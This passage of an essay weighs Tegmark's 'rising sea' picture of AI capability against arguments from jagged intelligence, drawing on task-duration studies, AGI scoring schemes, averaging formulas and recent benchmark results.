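Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide", but the term means something different from Tegmark's rising sea. It describes a nearly flat curve of success against task duration, which moves up as models improve. They contrast it with a "crashing wave", where success drops steeply beyond a certain duration, so a small improvement turns failure into success on tasks just past that point. Tegmark's sharp shoreline, where each task is either dry or submerged, is closer to the crashing wave. METR's earlier results on research and software tasks are also closer to it, with a slope four times as steep as the one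 Mertens and colleagues found. With METR's slope, making a task ten times longer would lower a model's success rate from 60% to about 34%, compared with 53% on the flatter slope.

The flat curve is compatible with a sharp shoreline, because duration is only a proxy for height. Suppose each task switches from failure to success when the water reaches it, but hour-long tasks vary widely in height, and so do day-long ones. The average success rate would then be middling at every duration, even though no single task had a middling success rate.

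The differences between occupations suggest that duration is a poor proxy. Models succeeded on 49.8% of legal tasks, which took people about 10 hours on average, and on 68.4% of tasks in construction and extraction, which took about 12. The highest rate was 69.0%, in installation, maintenance and repair. These last two rates cover only the written side of those jobs. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, so their sample leaves out the high ground in Tegmark's landscape.

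Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones about equally on short and long tasks. This detail counts against a single sea level, because if there were only one, how developers raise it shouldn't affect which tasks improve most.

### Moravec's map in late 2026

Moravec put theorem proving in the foothills, and the water has risen far since he wrote. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with at most four in any earlier year.

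That fits Tegmark's ordering only if AI has not yet reached social interaction, and it has already reached part of it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, though persuading a stranger is very different from maintaining a long friendship. In Mertens and colleagues' data, models did better on community and social service tasks (61.5%) than on computer and mathematical ones (55.6%). But the computer tasks took people almost twice as long on average, and a written answer leaves out most of what a social worker does in person, so the comparison is weak evidence that the order has reversed.

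None of the studies of language models tests locomotion or hand-eye coordination, so they can't show whether those peaks are still the highest. The nearest evidence comes from the neuropsychological study, in which the best models matched or exceeded people when given the tests as text, but generally did worse when given them as pictures. This agrees with Moravec's view that perception is hard for machines, although the newest models in that study date from late 2025.

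A bigger problem for the map is that each label covers tasks of very different heights. SuperSummary quotes *Life 3.0* as listing "mathematical theorem proving" among the things machines did well in 2017. A program had proved the Robbins conjecture two decades earlier, but in 2026 AI was still working through the famous open problems. Similarly, in games, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet in July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported on a complex board game that AI couldn't master.

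Moravec's estimates for vision differ by a factor of 10,000 between tracking a white line and finding objects in clutter. With ranges that wide, the claim that "theorem proving is lower than hand-eye coordination" can be true of the easiest tasks in each category and false of the hardest. A robot that follows a painted line is much easier to build than a program that proves a theorem mathematicians have worked on for a century.

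## The critics' case from uneven abilities, and the replies

Tasks that share a label on Moravec's map, or that look almost the same to us, can differ enormously in height. The Stanford AI Index 2026 found that AI models beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions but still fail at reading analog clocks, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for strong performance on some tasks combined with failure on others that people find similar or easier.

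The word "jagged" goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this a "jagged technological frontier". In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" to describe the uneven abilities of the models themselves.

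Uneven abilities across very different tasks are no problem for Tegmark, since his landscape already has arithmetic in the lowlands and walking on a peak. Unevenness among similar tasks is more of a problem. A map is useful because neighboring places tend to have similar heights, so if AI can do one task, it can probably do the ones near it. If heights vary sharply between similar tasks, a drawing with a few labeled peaks is little help in judging whether AI can do any particular task.

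The main critics who make this case don't mention Tegmark. One writes about how to test chatbots, and the others argue against Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, so their arguments apply only indirectly to Tegmark's landscape.

### When one skill doesn't predict the next

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, writes that people who have one skill often have similar skills, but that this isn't true of AI. Her best example is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

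Mitchell also gives reasons why a high score can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier ones. A network that classified skin lesions accurately relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photos of malignant lesions. Exams for people are also designed for test-takers who haven't memorized large parts of the internet. In Tegmark's terms, a high benchmark score shows that the tested spots are under water, but we can't assume the same of the ground around them.

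The studies that found one factor behind most of the differences between language models are compatible with each model failing unpredictably on single questions. Those studies compare averages over whole benchmarks, and models with higher averages on one benchmark can also have higher averages on others despite such failures.

Mitchell's examples are old by the standards of this field. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 easy questions, in families of four close variants. (The lead author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not Kevin Kelly.) One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. When one success in several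 tries was enough, they scored 100%. So they usually have the ability to answer these questions but don't do so reliably.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. On this evidence, failures like the kiwi one are now uncommon in the best models but still common in some cheaper ones. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

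The exam makes models look worse at easy tasks than they generally are. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. People also sometimes fail at tasks that most people can do.

The weakness in vision doesn't seem to come from this selection, though. *HumanSightBench* (2026) aimed to establish, independently of how models perform, that people can solve its 2,876 visual questions, and models still showed consistent weaknesses. This fits Moravec's view that perception is among the hardest things for machines. Much of the remaining jaggedness in the best models is therefore the kind that Tegmark's landscape predicts. Mitchell's warning still applies within vision, where a model may handle one picture and fail on a very similar one.

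### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect failures like these. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This is nearly Tegmark's definition, and like him they reject any single scale of intelligence.

Tegmark keeps AGI as a landmark, but the critics would drop the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They prefer to call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us.

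The critics say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a huge amount of information, but only to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Among language models the correlations are strong, so one number loses less information than they suggest, at least when we compare models with each other.

Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it a completely different label. Some critics take such errors as proof that the classifier never learned the concept. In their most useful argument, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this reasoning probably assumes a single scale of intelligence. On such a scale, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put a system far below us, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake only reveals a blind spot. Humans have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical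 illusions as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

The same reasoning applies to successes. High IQ scores may go together with wider abilities in humans, but that is a fact about humans, so a model's high score is no evidence that it has those abilities. Odd failures don't disprove great general ability, though a reliable failure at something people do well does refute dominance.

### A single score with Tegmark among its authors

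In October 2025 Tegmark co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which counts an AI as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, for a total out of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results.

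| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

This looks like the kind of rating that Tegmark rejected in *Life 3.0*, and the total depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted for 20% each and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20%, GPT-5 would score 79%. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32%.

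The tension is smaller at the top of the scale, because a score of 100% requires full marks in every ability, whatever the weights. That score is a less demanding version of the full flood, since the standard is a well-educated adult and physical tasks are left out. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Tegmark is one of 33 authors, so the paper is a poor guide to whether he changed his mind.

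The score is out of date as a description of current AI. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses informally that GPT-5.4 would do better when it runs as an agent, especially on memory.

### Averages that hide weak spots

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages. For *n* abilities with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>n</sub>*, the formula is

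AGI<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*<sup>*p*</sup>)/*n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula needs a separate definition, the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. A system with scores of 50 and 50 has the same ordinary average, 50, as a system with scores of 90 and 10. The balanced system stays at 50 for every value of *p*, but the uneven one drops to 30 at *p* = 0 and 18 at *p* = −1.

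Fourati's final score is the average of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the AGI paper) to 24%.

These low figures depend heavily on one score of zero. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. If that number were a hundred times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 25% without any change in what GPT-5 can do. The measure is good at exposing a weak spot, but it replaces one arbitrary choice with another. Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

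Gans explains how an AI with a good average can still be unreliable between tasks that look close together. In his economic model, tasks lie along a line and the AI has the right answers at scattered points. It has to interpolate between those points, and the expected error is larger in longer gaps. He compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Someone who needs this weighted average to be under 6 meters would wrongly trust the bridge if they relied on the 5-meter average.

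Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. Every part of the bridge is now safer, but the long spans still make up 80% of the walker's path. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

The model's conclusions depend partly on two assumptions. The first is that the average counts each span once, which makes it misleading. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would give the right figure. The second is that new pylons follow the same pattern as the old ones, so the unevenness persists. Developers can instead look for long gaps and fill those first.

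### One dry peak

The strictest version of the critics' case requires only that people stay better than machines at one task. No machine would then match people at every task, and the flood in Tegmark's landscape would never be complete. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some strengths as long as AI is built differently from us, even against machines that are extremely proficient at most of what professors and graduate students pride themselves on.

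A difference in design isn't enough to show this. A calculator and a person do arithmetic in different ways, and the calculator is better at all of it. The number of tasks is a better reason. Suppose there were 1,000 unrelated tasks and an AI had a 99% chance of matching people at each. Its chance of matching them at all 1,000 would be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Real tasks are related, which makes the chance much higher, but there are also far more than 1,000 of them.

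Gans's model gives a similar result if the pylons are placed at random. With *λ* pylons per meter, the share of the bridge that lies in spans longer than *L* is (1 + *λL*)e<sup>−*λL*</sup>. If *L* is twice the average span, that share is 41%. Doubling the number of pylons lowers the share to 9%, and doubling the number again lowers it to 0.3%. As more pylons are added, the share approaches zero but never reaches it.

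### Weaknesses that nobody can find

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter essay from July 2025, answers the objection with the parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody argues that no machine can be larger than a human, because height, weight and volume are different measures of size. The essay then defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer identify ways AI is less capable than humans.

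Glaring weaknesses can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Part of the apparent weakness therefore came from the setup rather than the model. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes the largest gaps in the AGI score, visual processing and continual learning, as tractable too.

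Still, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, so closing one gap doesn't show that all of them will close.

Tegmark's definition requires an AGI to be no worse than people at any task, while AGI Friday's requires only that people can't identify a task at which it is worse. This is an important drawback of the essay's definition, because whether a system qualifies then depends partly on how hard people look. A reader who commented on the essay expects that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb, but that they will learn to avoid what they do badly, much as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. A system that did this well could meet the essay's definition while still being worse than people at the tasks it avoids.

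### Enough water to matter

AGI Friday's second answer is that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in a few specific ways, but at some point those advantages stopped mattering. Humans can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them.

This answer abandons strict dominance and brings back weights, but the weights may not need to be precise. In the earlier table, program C lost to the human only when conversation, its one weak spot, had more than 40% of the weight. If its weak spot were one task in 1,000, with the same margins, that task would still need more than 40% of the weight for the human to come out ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that many weightings are equally plausible, but hardly anyone would find that one plausible unless nearly everything else depended on the task, as might be the case with long-term memory.

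AI may have large effects well before the flood is complete. Tegmark's chapter on the near future in *Life 3.0* discusses weapons and jobs, which AI can change while much of the landscape is still dry. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic and AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids.

This reply is harder to defend for jobs. Mitchell points out that a worker has to see how tasks relate and adapt when something changes, so a job isn't a collection of separate tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Mitchell writes that ten years later AI had replaced no radiologists, and there was a shortage of them.

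Reliability matters more in some uses than in others. The best models averaged 85.8% for consistency on easy questions, which would be alarming in a hospital, where a radiologist has to be right about nearly every patient. An attacker trying to break into a computer network may need to succeed only once, and those models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. Jaggedness therefore protects jobs better than it protects against attacks, at least where a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker.

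This reply means that the argument can no longer rely on AI being "smarter than humans". Anyone who predicts a particular effect has to say which tasks it requires and show that AI can do them reliably enough, and a plan with many different steps is more likely to include one that the AI does badly. The AGI Friday commenter thinks that a system attempting something really big would have trouble with such steps, and that the danger would remain but look weirder than in most depictions.
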